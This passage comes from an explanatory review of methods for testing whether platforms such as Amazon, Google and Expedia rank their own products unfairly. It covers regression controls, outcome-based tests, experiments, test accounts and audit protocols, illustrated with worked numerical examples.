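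To test how a missing feature could change their result, Jürgensmeier and Skiera invented two features and added each to the data. Adding one on which Amazon was ahead lowered the estimate from 1.6% to about −12%, and adding one on which Amazon was behind raised it to about 32%. (Their text gives the opposite directions in places, but these match their estimates.) A hidden strength in the platform's products is therefore the main threat to a finding of favouritism, and a hidden weakness is the main threat to a finding of no favouritism. They consider a hidden weakness unlikely because of Amazon's reputation for delivery and service. That is reasonable when the same product changes sellers, but less so for Amazon Basics, given the $1.75 result.

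### Controls that hide favouritism

Hidden quality can look like favouritism, so investigators have reason to add as many controls as possible, but some controls hide real favouritism. Suppose a platform gives a badge only to its own products and moves every product with a badge up four places. The badge and ownership variables are then identical, and no regression can separate their effects. Statistical software typically drops one of the two. If it drops ownership, the output shows a four-place gain from having a badge and no estimate of favouritism.

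The error is harder to notice if the platform also gives the badge to a quarter of third-party products. The regression can then separate the badge from ownership, and its estimates are that the badge raises a product four places and ownership has no effect. But every own product gains four places from the badge, while third-party products gain one on average, so own products have a three-place advantage. A regression without the badge as a control would attribute those three places to ownership. Whether this advantage is bias depends on what the badge represents, so the investigator should report both regressions and a third that replaces the badge with actual delivery time.

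Some of Jürgensmeier and Skiera's controls are closely tied to whether Amazon is the seller. Amazon's own offers always had the Prime label, compared with about 40% of outside sellers' offers in the best-selling samples. Amazon also has no seller rating, so they gave it a perfect 100. These two controls probably hid little self-preferencing. In the combined sample, the Prime label was associated with only about 3% more visibility and the seller rating with almost none, and assuming a rating of 80, 90 or 95 for Amazon did not change the conclusions.

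Controlling for sales is a bigger problem, because sales depend partly on visibility. Suppose a platform lists its own cable and an equally good rival equally high in its ordinary results, but advertises its own heavily, so it sells 200 a week while the rival sells 100. A regression that controls for sales would predict a higher rank for the platform's cable. Because the two cables rank equally, the regression would wrongly imply that the platform is holding back its own.

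Something similar may have happened with Amazon Basics. Before any controls, its products were only about 10% less visible than competitors, so most of the measured penalty appears only after adding controls. They also sold better and had 4.5 times as many reviews, and their extra advertising could have contributed to both. This study is not enough to conclude that Amazon gives its own brand half the visibility it deserves.

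The same question arises with sponsored listings. If Amazon pays for its advertising slots like any other seller, controlling for them makes sense. If it gets them for free, they are a form of self-preferencing, and controlling for them hides it. The choice can't have mattered much in Farronato and colleagues' data, since Amazon sponsored 25% of its own brands' listings and other sellers sponsored 23% of theirs.

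### Checks that make a result more credible

One check is to run the same test on brands that the platform doesn't own, since any advantage they have must come from something other than self-preferencing, such as a name that shoppers trust. Farronato and colleagues did this for 86 major brands, including Duracell and Pampers, and found that they gained only 0.7 places, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A well-known name therefore seems unlikely to explain Amazon's 3.9-place advantage.

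Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, did this on a larger scale. He ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from mid-2023 to March 2024, and kept about 150 results from each. With a few controls, Amazon's brands ranked 24 places higher than expected. He then estimated the same figure for 142 other common brands, and Amazon's was among the largest. But Kleenex, Sony and Duracell also ranked much higher than expected, so brand appeal alone can produce a large advantage. Waldfogel calls his figure a "rank differential" instead of a measure of bias.

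His figure of 24 places is not directly comparable with Farronato and colleagues' 3.8, because his lists were about twice as long, which left more places to gain, and he had fewer controls. Investigators should report the length of the list alongside the number of places.

Adding controls in stages shows how much the estimated advantage depends on them. In Farronato and colleagues' study, the recorded features cut the advantage from 6.2 places to 3.8, a drop of 2.3. To eliminate the rest, hidden features would have to remove about 1.7 times as much as all the recorded ones did. The result suggests self-preferencing, but hidden quality could still explain it, because the missing features include clicks and purchases, which online shops rely on heavily to rank products.

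The formula for hidden quality gives a similar bound. If each unit of quality earns two places, the platform's own products would need a hidden lead of 1.9 units to account for 3.8 places. Investigators can judge that lead more easily if they convert it to a recorded feature, such as star rating. If the regression shows that a tenth of a star earns half a place, the hidden lead would have to be worth about three-quarters of a star, which is a lot when most products have between four and five. If a lead worth only a tenth of a star could account for the difference, the result would be unreliable.

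Repeating the test across many searches guards against an unlucky or hand-picked sample, but counting listings overstates the evidence. When one product moves up a page, others must move down, so their positions are not independent. Farronato and colleagues therefore treated each search as a single cluster when calculating margins of error. The 2,425 searches that returned no Amazon brand don't directly help to estimate α, though they help to estimate how much price and ratings matter. Running the same search every week adds less information than running new ones, because the results barely change.

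It also helps to split the results by category. If a platform favours its own batteries by eight places and treats everything else neutrally, the average advantage across ten equally common categories is less than one place.

### Sudden changes and missing products

Hidden quality usually changes slowly, so a sudden change in the measured advantage probably comes from the platform. Waldfogel (2024) found that the advantage of Amazon's brands shrank from roughly 30 places to 20 in October 2023, while other major brands' positions did not change. This result appears in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, a later version of his study. The EU had designated Amazon a gatekeeper a month before the drop, and the FTC had just filed its lawsuit.

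Amazon said in its March 2024 compliance report that its ranking models do not distinguish between its own products and those of others. That is hard to reconcile with a sudden change that affected only its own brands, unless Amazon changed how its ranking treats some feature that those brands happen to share. We can't tell from the change alone whether the ranking was fair before or after. Amazon may have stopped favouring its brands, favoured them less, or started to disadvantage them. It is also hard to say which authority prompted the change, because it appeared both inside and outside the EU.

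Only about a quarter of the change came from the same products moving down the page. The rest came from which products Amazon included in the first three pages of results. A regression on the listings that appear can miss this favouritism, because products the platform leaves out have no position to record.

Waldfogel measured the share of available products that appeared in search results each week. He counted a product as available for a search in a given week if it had appeared in the results for that search in the previous 30 days and did so again in the next 30. This excluded products that Amazon had stopped selling, which mattered because it was dropping some of its brands at the time. Before October, nearly 55% of the available Amazon-brand products appeared in the results in a given week, and afterwards about 45% did. The share for other products stayed at about 57%.

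## Comparing what buyers do with equally ranked products

A regression on recorded features is unreliable when the platform knows things about product quality that the investigator can't see. The outcome-based test avoids this problem by comparing how well products sell after the platform has ranked them. Suppose a shop's own products and third-party products each appear in third place in 1,000 similar searches, and buyers choose the shop's products 30 times and the third-party products 50 times. If the shop ranked products by how well it expected them to sell, both groups should have sold about equally well from the same position. The shop's own products sold worse, so it probably ranked them too high.

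The investigator can use this test without knowing why buyers preferred the third-party products. However, the test requires sales figures, which platforms rarely publish, and it can't detect faults that buyers don't notice.

### From discrimination to rankings

The economist Gary Becker devised this kind of test to detect discrimination. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2023) explains it with Becker's example of mortgage lending. If a bank approves black applicants only when they are exceptionally safe borrowers, its loans to them may earn more than its loans to white applicants. The higher profit suggests that the bank turned away black applicants who would have been as profitable as some of the white applicants it accepted. Becker recognized that people who act on a bias give something up, as the bank gives up profit and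 the shop gives up 20 sales in every 1,000 searches.

*Playlisting Favorites*, by Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, applies the idea to platforms by treating a product's rank as the platform's forecast of its success. If one type of product does better than others with the same rank, the platform is biased against that type.

### A model of buyers and rankings

Reimers and Waldfogel turn this idea into a model that can also estimate what bias costs buyers. Each buyer sees a ranked list and either picks the product with the highest utility or buys nothing. The utility of product j to buyer i is

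u_ij = δ0_j + γ·r_j + ε_ij

- u_ij is how much buyer i wants product j;
- δ0_j is the product's appeal regardless of position, which depends on its price and its other features;
- r_j is its position, with 1 at the top;
- γ is the change in utility from moving down one place, which is negative because people pay less attention to lower positions;
- ε_ij is buyer i's personal taste, which varies at random.

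Under a standard assumption about how tastes vary, the share of buyers who choose product j is

s_j = exp(δ0_j + γ·r_j) ÷ (1 + Σ exp(δ0_k + γ·r_k)).

Σ adds up the terms for every product k on the list, and the 1 represents buying nothing. Consumer surplus, CS, is

CS = (M ÷ m) × ln(1 + Σ exp(δ0_k + γ·r_k)),

where M is the number of buyers and m is how much utility falls when a price rises by €1.

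The platform lists products in order of an index, from highest to lowest:

I_j = κ1·ln(p_j) + κ2·δ0_j + ψ·own_j + e_j

- I_j is product j's score, and p_j is its price;
- κ1 is the weight the platform gives to price, and κ2 the weight it gives to appeal;
- own_j is 1 for the platform's own products and 0 for third-party products;
- ψ is the bonus that the platform adds for its own products, or the penalty if ψ is negative;
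- e_j covers anything else that affects the order.

If κ1 and ψ are zero, the platform ranks by appeal alone. This is best for buyers, because the products they like most get the most visible positions. If κ1 equals κ2 and ψ is zero, the platform ranks by price times expected sales, which comes very close to maximising sellers' total revenue. Reimers and Waldfogel don't count any compromise between these two rankings as biased, but they count a nonzero ψ as bias because the platform then reduces the value buyers or sellers get in order to promote certain products.

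A platform that maximises its own income will often choose a positive ψ. It will weight each product's expected revenue by the share of the price it keeps, which favours its own products if it keeps a larger share on them. A shop that keeps 15% of the price of a rival's cable and 25% of the price of its own will therefore act as if κ1 and κ2 were both 1 and ψ were ln(0.25 ÷ 0.15), or about 0.51.

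### Two cables in the model

Suppose a shop's own cable has an appeal of 1.0, a rival's has an appeal of 1.4, and each step down the list lowers a product's utility to buyers by 0.5 (γ = −0.5). When ranking products, the shop ignores price (κ1 = 0), gives appeal a weight of 1 (κ2 = 1) and adds a bonus of 0.5 for its own cable (ψ = 0.5).

| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Index of the shop's own cable | 1.0 | 1.5 |
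| Index of the rival's cable | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cable in first place | Rival's | Shop's own |
| Buyers choosing the shop's own cable | 22.4% | 39.8% |
| Buyers choosing the rival's cable | 55.2% | 36.0% |
| Buyers choosing neither | 22.4% | 24.2% |
| Log term in consumer surplus | 1.495 | 1.421 |

The bonus reduces consumer surplus by about 5%, or about 15 cents per shopper if a €1 price rise lowers utility by 0.5. The bonus has no effect if it doesn't change the order. For example, if the rival's cable had an appeal of 1.6, it would stay in first place and buyers would lose nothing.

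### From the model to a test

Products in the same position have roughly the same index. If the platform adds a bonus for its own products, they can reach that position with less appeal than third-party products at the same price. In the example, the shop's own cable has an appeal of 1.0 and ranks equally with a third-party cable that has an appeal of 1.5. Sales from a given position are proportional to exp(appeal), so the shop's cable sells exp(−0.5) ≈ 61% as many units as the third-party one.

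The investigator works backwards from sales to the bonus with the regression

ln(q_j) = μ_r + a·ln(p_j) + b·own_j + ν_j.

Here q_j is the number of units sold, μ_r is a constant for each position, a is the effect of price, and ν_j is the unexplained remainder. The key number is b, the gap in log sales between own and third-party products with the same position and price. It equals −ψ ÷ κ2, so a negative b means the platform favours its own products. (Reimers and Waldfogel print a plus sign before this term, but rearranging the index gives a minus, and they interpret their results that way.) The regression includes price because a platform that cares about revenue will rank an expensive product higher than its unit sales alone would justify.

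The test assumes that a given position helps the platform's own products and third-party products equally. If the platform also gives its own products larger photos, they will sell more from the same position. The investigator may then attribute the extra sales to the products' appeal and miss favouritism in the ranking.

Reimers and Waldfogel compared this test with conditioning on observables, using simulated data in which they had set the bias. The simulated platform ranked products by two features that affected sales, but the investigator could see only one. Reimers and Waldfogel varied the size of the bias and how closely the hidden feature was linked to ownership, and ran 500 simulations of each combination, each with 200 markets of 50 products.

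The outcome-based test correctly identified the direction or absence of bias in 98% of the simulations, compared with 78% for conditioning on observables. When there was no bias, conditioning on observables was right only 13% of the time, about what would be expected if it worked only when the hidden feature was unrelated to ownership. The outcome-based test never reported bias in the wrong direction, though it missed some small biases. But the simulated platform ranked products by expected sales plus a fixed bonus, as the test assumes, so a real platform is likely to be harder to judge.

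### Ebooks, hotels and songs

Reimers and Waldfogel then ran both tests on data from three real platforms.

| Platform and products tested | Conditioning on observables | Outcome-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kindle deals, books published by Amazon | Ranked 24% better, so favoured | Sold 50% less at the same rank and price, so favoured |
| Expedia, chain hotels | Ranked about 0.6 places worse, so disfavoured | Booked more often at the same rank, so disfavoured by about 1.8 places |
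| Spotify, songs from major labels | Ranked 1.2 places better, so favoured | Streamed about 47% more at the same rank, so disfavoured by about 4.2 places |

Amazon promotes about 50 ebooks a day on its Kindle Daily Deal page, including some that it publishes itself. Reimers and Waldfogel collected 76 of these lists in 2022. Amazon's books were in 17th or 18th place on average, and other publishers' books were in 26th or 27th. But during the promotions, Amazon's books sold about 64 copies a day, while the others sold 139. Amazon's books also cost about half as much, so if Amazon ranked by revenue, its books would need to sell more copies than the others to get the same position.

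The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Reimers and Waldfogel calculate that without bias the rank number of Amazon's books would be about 43 times higher, which would put almost all of them last. They divide the sales gap of 0.714 by 0.190, the rate at which log sales fall with log rank, and take the exponential. Varying that rate by two standard errors in either direction gives figures from 24 to 103.

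The sales figures are also uncertain because they are estimated from Amazon's sales rankings. Nearly all of Amazon's books are available through its subscription library, Kindle Unlimited, and Reimers and Waldfogel aren't sure whether the estimates separate borrowed copies from sold ones. If the estimates leave out borrowed copies, Amazon's books are more popular than they seem, and the test overstates the bias.

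Expedia doesn't own hotels, so Reimers and Waldfogel tested whether in 2013 it treated chain hotels differently from independent ones. Users booked the average listing only about 4% of the time, and at the same position they were 0.8 percentage points more likely to book a chain hotel than an independent one. Both tests suggest that Expedia ranked chains too low, but the outcome-based estimate is about three times as large as the other.

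The major record labels own stakes in Spotify, so Reimers and Waldfogel tested whether it favoured major-label songs. They used the top 20 positions of Spotify's New Music Friday playlists in 26 countries in 2017. The two tests produced opposite results. One explanation is that major-label songs have advantages not captured in the recorded features, such as marketing. Spotify's curators may have anticipated some of this advantage and moved the songs up 1.2 places, but still underestimated how popular they would be.

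The Spotify data also include streams only for songs that reached a country's top 200, and Reimers and Waldfogel gave every other song the lowest figure observed. The difference therefore depends heavily on how many songs reached the top 200. In the sample, 43% of major-label songs did, compared with 24% of independent songs.

### What biased rankings cost buyers

To estimate the harm to Kindle buyers, Reimers and Waldfogel re-ranked the books with ψ set to zero. Amazon's books fell from an average rank of 17.5 to 41.1. The actual ranking gave buyers 3.3% less consumer surplus and sellers 5.3% less revenue than this one. For Expedia, the losses were only 0.06% and 0.23%. Reimers and Waldfogel say these figures illustrate the method more than they measure bias on the platforms.

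The estimates assume that prices stay the same when the ranking changes. Reimers and Waldfogel justify this with Waldfogel's finding that Amazon's brands did not change their prices relative to other products when they fell about ten places in its search results in 2023. If steering weakens price competition, as in De Cornière and Taylor's model, the loss to buyers is larger than estimated.

Lee and Musolff (2023), in *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search*, find that favouring Amazon can benefit buyers. They studied Amazon's choice of default seller for about 50,000 products between 2018 and 2020. Because every seller on a product page offers the same item, differences in product quality can't explain the choice. Amazon gave its own offers an advantage worth about a 6% price cut, on top of the advantage it gives to any offer that uses its warehouses. But buyers also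 valued Amazon's offers as if they were 29% cheaper, perhaps because they trust Amazon more to handle returns or avoid counterfeits. If the 29% figure is right, Amazon favoured its own offers less than buyers' preferences would justify.

Lee and Musolff estimate that this favouritism gave buyers an extra $9 per product per month, or about $0.7 billion in total. About a third of buyers consider only the default offer, so they benefit when it is the one they would have chosen anyway. The model allows outside sellers to change their prices or leave the market, and Lee and Musolff find little effect on either. But it holds Amazon's prices constant, and buyers could lose if Amazon used its advantage to raise them by more than 2%.

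The 29% figure is the weakest part of this argument. Lee and Musolff had sales records for only one outside seller per product, and none for Amazon. They inferred how much buyers liked Amazon from how much the outside seller's sales fell when Amazon was also selling the product. Anything else that reduced those sales would make Amazon look more popular than it is. An investigator with access to Amazon's sales records could check the estimate directly.

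How much buyers value a platform's own products also depends on the category. Farronato and colleagues estimate that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus by more than 10% in some categories and by much less in others.

### Why averages can mislead

The outcome-based test can go wrong when a platform decides only whether to feature an offer, instead of ranking many offers. Suppose a shop features every offer that it expects at least 5% of viewers to buy, regardless of who supplies it. Half of the featured third-party offers sell to 5% of viewers and half to 15%, for an average of 10%, while the shop's own featured offers all sell to 6%. Under the test, this gap counts as evidence that the shop favours its own offers, but it arises only because some third-party offers are far above the cutoff.

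Comparing average purchase rates can also miss favouritism. Suppose the shop features its own offers if it expects at least 3% of viewers to buy them, but requires 5% from third-party offers. If half of its own featured offers sell to 3% of viewers and half to 17%, and the featured third-party offers average 10%, the two averages match even though the shop set a lower threshold for its own products.

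A gap in favour of own products is also hard to interpret. Haupt gives an example in which 12% of viewers click on a platform's own offers in the Buy Box and 10% click on third-party offers with similar recorded features. This doesn't prove that the platform is biased, because its own offers may appeal to buyers in ways that weren't recorded. Haupt would compare only offers that the platform expected to do equally well.

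The problem is smaller in a long ranked list, where a product in 17th place is usually only slightly better than the one in 18th, so products in the same position tend to be similar. Products in first place can differ more, because no position above first separates a good product from an outstanding one. Suppose the platform's own cable is first in one search, where 8% of viewers buy it and 4% would buy the next best product. In another search, a third party's headphones are first, where 20% of viewers buy them and 15% would buy the next best product. Both products deserve first place, but comparing their purchase rates would suggest that the platform ranked its cable too high. An investigator should compare searches in the same category and check whether the result holds when first-place products are excluded.

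### Offers that only just qualify

A better comparison uses only the offers that barely qualified, which economists call marginal offers. In the shop that required 3% from its own offers and 5% from others, comparing marginal offers would reveal the lower standard for the shop's own. But an investigator can't find marginal offers by picking those with the lowest sales, because some of those are good offers that happened to sell poorly that week.

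One way to find marginal offers is to look at what happens when the platform becomes more or less strict. Studies of bail decisions do this by comparing judges who handle randomly assigned cases, because the defendants whom only the more lenient judges release are the marginal ones. A shop might similarly feature 100 offers on some days and 110 on others. If the average share of viewers who buy is 10% with 100 offers and 9.5% with 110, the extra ten offers sold to an average of 4.5%:

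(110 × 9.5% − 100 × 10%) ÷ 10 = 4.5%.

An investigator would do this calculation separately for the platform's own offers and for third-party offers. It works only if the extra offers don't take sales from the others and the days are otherwise similar.

Even perfect data on marginal offers aren't always enough, as Canay and colleagues show. Their analysis concerns bail judges, but it also applies to platforms. Suppose that Y is 1 if a viewer buys an offer and 0 otherwise, and that V is everything the platform knows about the offer apart from who supplies it. The comparison of marginal offers is valid if the platform features an offer whenever

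E[Y | own, V] ≥ t(own),

where E[Y | own, V] is the expected share of viewers who buy, and t(own) is a cutoff that may differ between own and third-party offers but not within either group. The gap between the two groups' marginal offers then equals the gap between the cutoffs. In the example with cutoffs of 3% and 5%, the marginal own offers sell to two percentage points fewer viewers, which is the size of the bias.

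If the cutoff also depends on V, the comparison can show bias where there is none, miss bias that exists, or get its direction wrong. Suppose a shop requires at least 5% of viewers to buy an offer with next-day delivery and 8% to buy a slower one, whoever supplies it, because slow deliveries lead to complaints. Half of the shop's own offers and half of the third-party offers arrive the next day. The shop's own slow offers all sell to well over 8% of viewers, so its marginal offers are fast ones that sell to 5%. The third parties' fast offers all sell to well over 5%, so their marginal offers are slow ones that sell to 8%. The shop's own offers appear to face a lower standard, even though the shop treats both groups equally and delivery speed is unrelated to ownership.

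The investigator can fix this by comparing offers with similar delivery speeds, but only if the data include delivery speed. The outcome-based test therefore requires the investigator to know the platform's other reasons for featuring a product, though not everything that makes the product good. An investigator with legal powers can ask the platform to list these reasons and then test whether each one affects the ranking.

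Even a valid test doesn't show why the cutoffs differ. Canay and colleagues identify three possible causes: a preference for one group, mistaken forecasts, and costs or benefits that the measured outcome leaves out. A platform might overestimate demand for its own products because it trained its forecasting software on sales from a period when those products had better positions. This would probably still count as more favourable treatment under the DMA. The difference between a mistake and a preference could matter a great deal in the FTC's case against Amazon, because the FTC alleges that Amazon knew other products were better. An investigator should therefore ask for the platform's original forecasts as well as its sales records.

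Investigators can account for some of the omitted costs and benefits by changing the outcome they measure. For example, if a shop ranks its own cables higher because buyers return fewer of them, investigators can count only the purchases that buyers keep.

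## Running experiments and using the platform's own data

Conditioning on observables and the outcome-based test both rely on rankings the platform chose, so an investigator can never be sure what else influenced them. An experiment changes the page for a random group of users and not for the rest, so the groups differ only in what they see. An outsider can decide who searches and can alter what volunteers see. Only the platform can change the ranking for ordinary shoppers, so that experiment needs its cooperation or a legal order.

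### Test accounts

The simplest outside method is scraping, in which a script requests pages and saves them. The investigator has to decide what to search for, and platforms rarely publish what people type. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Google Search Results* (2020) measured how much of Google's results page went to Google's own content. Its reporters had to build their own sample of searches because no current random sample was public. The choice of searches affects the result, since hotel searches would probably return far more of Google's content than searches for poems.

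Scraping shows what one visitor sees. To test whether a platform treats visitors differently, investigators use sock puppets, which are scripted accounts that imitate a particular kind of user. In *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) consider this closer to an experiment than ordinary scraping is, because the investigator controls the accounts' characteristics. For example, 20 accounts with a paid membership and 20 without could search for the same cables at the same time.

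Identical accounts may also get different results, so the investigator should measure that variation first. Suppose the position of the shop's own cable varies between identical accounts with a standard deviation of four places. The difference in average position between two groups of 20 accounts then has a standard error of about 1.3 places. The cable would have to rank about 2.5 places higher on average for members for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

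Test accounts can't show what buyers want, because the scripts that run them have no product preferences. To study those preferences, an investigator needs real people and can use a browser extension to both record and change the pages they see.

### Hiding Amazon's brands from volunteers

Farronato and colleagues recruited American adults through Facebook advertisements in 2023 and asked them to install the Webmunk browser extension. The 1,549 people in the main sample each added products from six categories, such as batteries or toilet paper, to an Amazon wishlist. The researchers picked one in three participants at random, bought them an item from their list and gave them the rest of $50 as a gift card, so people had a reason to choose things they wanted.

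The extension assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group saw Amazon as usual, another saw it without Amazon's brands, and the third saw it with the same number of products hidden at random. The third group was necessary because the extension also had to delete some panels that mix Amazon's brands with others. Participants who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose sponsored listings 2.7 percentage points more often than those who saw the usual site, but no more often than those with random products hidden. Without the third group, the researchers might have attributed the increase to the missing brands.

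Amazon's brands made up 9% of choices on the usual site and 2% when the extension hid them. The share didn't fall to zero because some participants could still reach these brands in other ways, such as through old orders. People who couldn't see them chose products with similar prices, star ratings and delivery, but with about 19,000 reviews on average instead of 28,000. They didn't search more, and over the next eight weeks they didn't visit other shops more.

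The finding on prices is less precise than it looks. The average chosen product was 9 cents cheaper, give or take 77 cents, in the group that had the brands hidden than in the group that had random products hidden. But hiding the brands reduced their share of choices by only 8.4 percentage points. If it affected nobody else's choice, the people who switched could have ended up with products anywhere from $10 cheaper to $8 more expensive, compared with an average product price of about $21.

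The extension also created random variation in rank, which outsiders rarely get. When it hid a product, the ones below moved up, so a product that Amazon had ranked ninth might appear sixth. By comparing products with the same original rank but different positions on the screen, the researchers could separate the effect of position from whatever had led Amazon to rank the product there. They used this variation in the model from which they estimated that buyers would lose if Amazon's brands were removed. Just over a tenth of that loss came from other sellers raising their prices, so in this model the price pressure at the centre of the supermarket argument accounts for little of what buyers gain from the brands.

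The experiment measures whether shoppers would miss Amazon's brands, not whether Amazon ranks them fairly. A platform could rank its own cable far too high even if some shoppers would be sorry to lose it. The participants were also frequent Amazon shoppers who used a computer, and eight weeks is a short time for people to change where they shop.

### Google's local results against an alternative

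In a 2015 working paper, the economist Michael Luca, the law professor Tim Wu and data scientists from Yelp randomly varied the box of local businesses that people saw on a Google results page. One version contained only Google's own content. The other drew on outside review sites and used Google's ordinary search ranking to choose the results on merit. People were about 40% more likely to engage with the second version. Yelp competes with Google for reviews, so it had an interest in the result.

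Kim and Luca (2019), in *Product Quality and Entering Through Tying*, developed this into a study of how Google tied its reviews to its search engine, and again concluded that users preferred a box that included competitors' reviews. Curto Millet, Lewis and Stoddart (2022), in *Local Search Quality*, objected that the control group had seen a degraded version of Google's box. Curto Millet is an economist at Google and the other two are consultants, but the objection is serious. Suppose that out of every 100 people, 40 would click on the real box, 30 click on the degraded copy, and 42 click on the box with competitors' reviews. The experiment would report a 40% improvement when the true figure is 5%.

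An earlier paper, *Local Search Quality* (2019), also disputed the motive, because Google had left out Yelp's content after Yelp sent it a cease-and-desist notice. This matters if a case depends on Google's intentions, but it doesn't affect which box people found more useful.

Researchers can avoid relying on a poor copy of a platform by using a browser extension that alters the live page. An article in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, describes such an experiment on Google's AI Overview summaries. The researchers found no measurable improvement in how users rated their searches or how easily they found information. Google had said that the summaries sent better visitors to other websites, but people who clicked through stayed no longer than those in the control group. Such a result weakens the defence that a platform's own feature is better for users, if the experiment was large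 enough to detect a modest improvement.

### When Amazon runs out of stock

Unplanned events can sometimes substitute for an experiment. *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations* (Chen and Tsai, 2021) uses periods when Amazon runs out of a product that outside sellers still have. The product is the same, but Amazon no longer earns a retail margin on it. If Amazon's software recommended products on merit alone, the product should keep most of its recommendations.

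One study examined Amazon's "Frequently Bought Together" panel, which suggests up to two products to go with the one on the page. It covered 6.7 million products, each checked five times, typically ten days apart. When Amazon ran out of a product, the probability that the panel recommended it fell by eight percentage points. A 20% change in the product's price or popularity shifted that probability by only 0.3 points.

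One innocent explanation is that shoppers like the product less when Amazon isn't the seller, as Lee and Musolff's work on the Buy Box suggests. Chen and Tsai tested this by treating the outside sellers' offers as if they cost twice as much as they did, and the price difference still couldn't explain the fall. Amazon's products also did better than those of outside sellers who use its warehouses, so fast delivery isn't the whole explanation. Recommendations for Amazon's products were also less effective at producing sales, which is the result we would expect from an outcome-based test if Amazon were favouring them. Chen and Tsai's published article (2024) reports the same eight-point fall.

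The checks don't rule out a practical reason that an outsider can't examine. Outside sellers may hold too few units to meet the demand that a recommendation brings, and the software may allow for that. The method also doesn't work for Amazon Basics, because when Amazon runs out of its own brand there is usually no other seller to compare.

Differences between countries can serve the same purpose. *What's in the Box?* examines the "similar item to consider" box on the pages of Amazon Basics products. Amazon often recommends a rival's product there on its US site but suppresses these recommendations on its Canadian site. Rival products that were recommended in the US but not in Canada sold 11% less. This comparison assumes that the US recommendations reflect merit, and Canadian shoppers may differ from American ones.

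A launch is another useful event to study, but the results are hard to generalise. In 2011, Google added its own flight search and Zagat's restaurant ratings to its results. *Vertical Integration and Antitrust in Search Markets* (Chiou, 2016) found that the flight service reduced clicks to competing travel agencies in general searches, while the restaurant ratings increased clicks.

### Tests with the platform's own tools

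Sellers and advertisers have a little more access, since many platforms let them compare two versions of an advertisement. These tests are less random than they appear, because the platform's software uses the content of each version to predict who will respond and shows it to those people. The two versions therefore reach different audiences.

Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, separated the software's response from people's by running three versions of an advertisement on Meta. One was the original, one added a phrase aimed at women, and one gave the software the phrase but showed users the original. The second version raised women's share of the audience by 1.39 percentage points. The third raised it by 2.07 points through the software alone, so showing users the phrase had lowered it by 0.68.

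The same design would help with delivery badges. A platform could record a cable's badge in its ranking software without showing the badge to shoppers. Any rise in rank would come from the software's use of the badge, and any further rise in sales once the badge is shown would come from shoppers' response to it. Outside sellers usually can't set this up, because platforms tend to show shoppers the same badge that the software uses.

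### Code, documents and random ranks

An investigator who has the ranking code can rerun old searches with a product's label switched from own to third-party. If the results of 10,000 searches stay in the same order, the software doesn't use the label directly. It may still use the product's badge, so the next run should switch that too. Neither run shows whether the software's sales forecasts are accurate, or why the company designed it that way. Internal documents can help explain the design, as when FTC staff learned from them that Google had changed its raters' instructions along with its ranking.

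Randomizing the order of products can show whether a product deserves its rank. Suppose a shop puts its own cable first for 5,000 random shoppers and a rival's cable first for another 5,000. In the first group, 250 people buy a cable and keep it, and in the second, 325 do. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, more than three times its standard error. The shop's usual order, with its own cable first, therefore serves these shoppers worse than putting the rival's cable first.

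### Haupt's audit protocol

Haupt combines these kinds of evidence in a procedure that lets a platform show it isn't favouring itself. Under his definition, a platform isn't self-preferencing if ownership affects a product's rank only through calibrated predictions of how buyers would respond, and the procedure tests whether this condition holds.

1. **Keep logs.** For each product it shows, the platform records who owns it, which features feed directly into the ranking, the predicted response at every rank, and what the buyer did. It also saves the ranking rule and the prediction software as they were at that moment.
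2. **Screen for proxies.** The platform applies the proxy screen, which keeps features closely tied to ownership from affecting the ranking directly.
3. **Randomise a small slice of traffic.** On perhaps 0.01% of pages, the platform orders products at random, with known probabilities. From these pages it learns how often people buy each kind of product at each rank.
4. **Check calibration.** The platform compares its predictions with what buyers did on the randomised pages and publishes the errors.
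5. **Check the declared rule.** The platform tests whether the rankings that users saw across the whole site match those its declared rule would have produced.

If a platform can't randomise, Haupt allows it to correct its predictions using ordinary traffic, with a method economists call doubly robust. Suppose the software predicts that 8% of viewers will buy a cable when it is ranked first. In 1,000 comparable page views, the cable came first 250 times and sold 25 times on those occasions, five more than predicted. Because it came first in a quarter of the page views, each of those sales counts four times. The correction is therefore 5 × 4 ÷ 1,000, or two percentage points, and the new estimate is 10%. The method works if either the predictions or the probabilities of getting each rank are right. It fails if the software ranked the cable first on those 250 occasions because of something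 the logs leave out.

The calibration check needs strengthening. Haupt's measure is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. If 5% of viewers buy a cable from a given rank, a perfect prediction scores 0.0475 per view at that rank. A prediction of 6%, which is a fifth too high, scores almost the same, at 0.0476. An investigator should instead compare average predictions with actual purchase rates, separately for the platform's own and third-party products, because overestimating only the platform's own products would move them up the page.

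The last step has a similar weakness. Haupt asks the platform to report that it could not reject its declared rule, but a small sample often can't show that a rule is false. Suppose the rule should put the shop's own cable first on 50% of pages and the real figure is 51%. With a sample of 1,000 pages, the margin of error is three points and the shop passes, while with 100,000 pages the margin is 0.3 points and it fails. The regulator should therefore set the sample size. It should also read the declared rule, since a rule that openly adds a bonus for the shop's own products would fit the rankings perfectly.

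The logs cover only products that the platform showed, so an investigator should ask for the full list of products that the software considered, including those it dropped before ranking.

### How much random traffic is enough

Suppose a shop serves 100 million pages a day. A 0.01% slice is 10,000 pages. Assume that each page tests one product at a given rank, half of the products are the shop's own, and about 5% of viewers buy. The smallest gap in purchase rates that the investigator can reliably detect is

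gap = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the purchase rate and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pages with own and third-party products. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. With 5,000 pages in each group, the answer is 1.2 percentage points. A day's data would probably reveal that the shop's own products sell to 3.8% of viewers when rivals sell to 5% from the same rank, but would often miss 4.5% against 5%.

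Groups in real experiments are seldom equal, and the formula assumes that every page is independent. In Pal and Susarla's experiment, the platform's software behaved differently from day to day. A simple formula was accurate for clicks but understated the variance of another outcome about fivefold.

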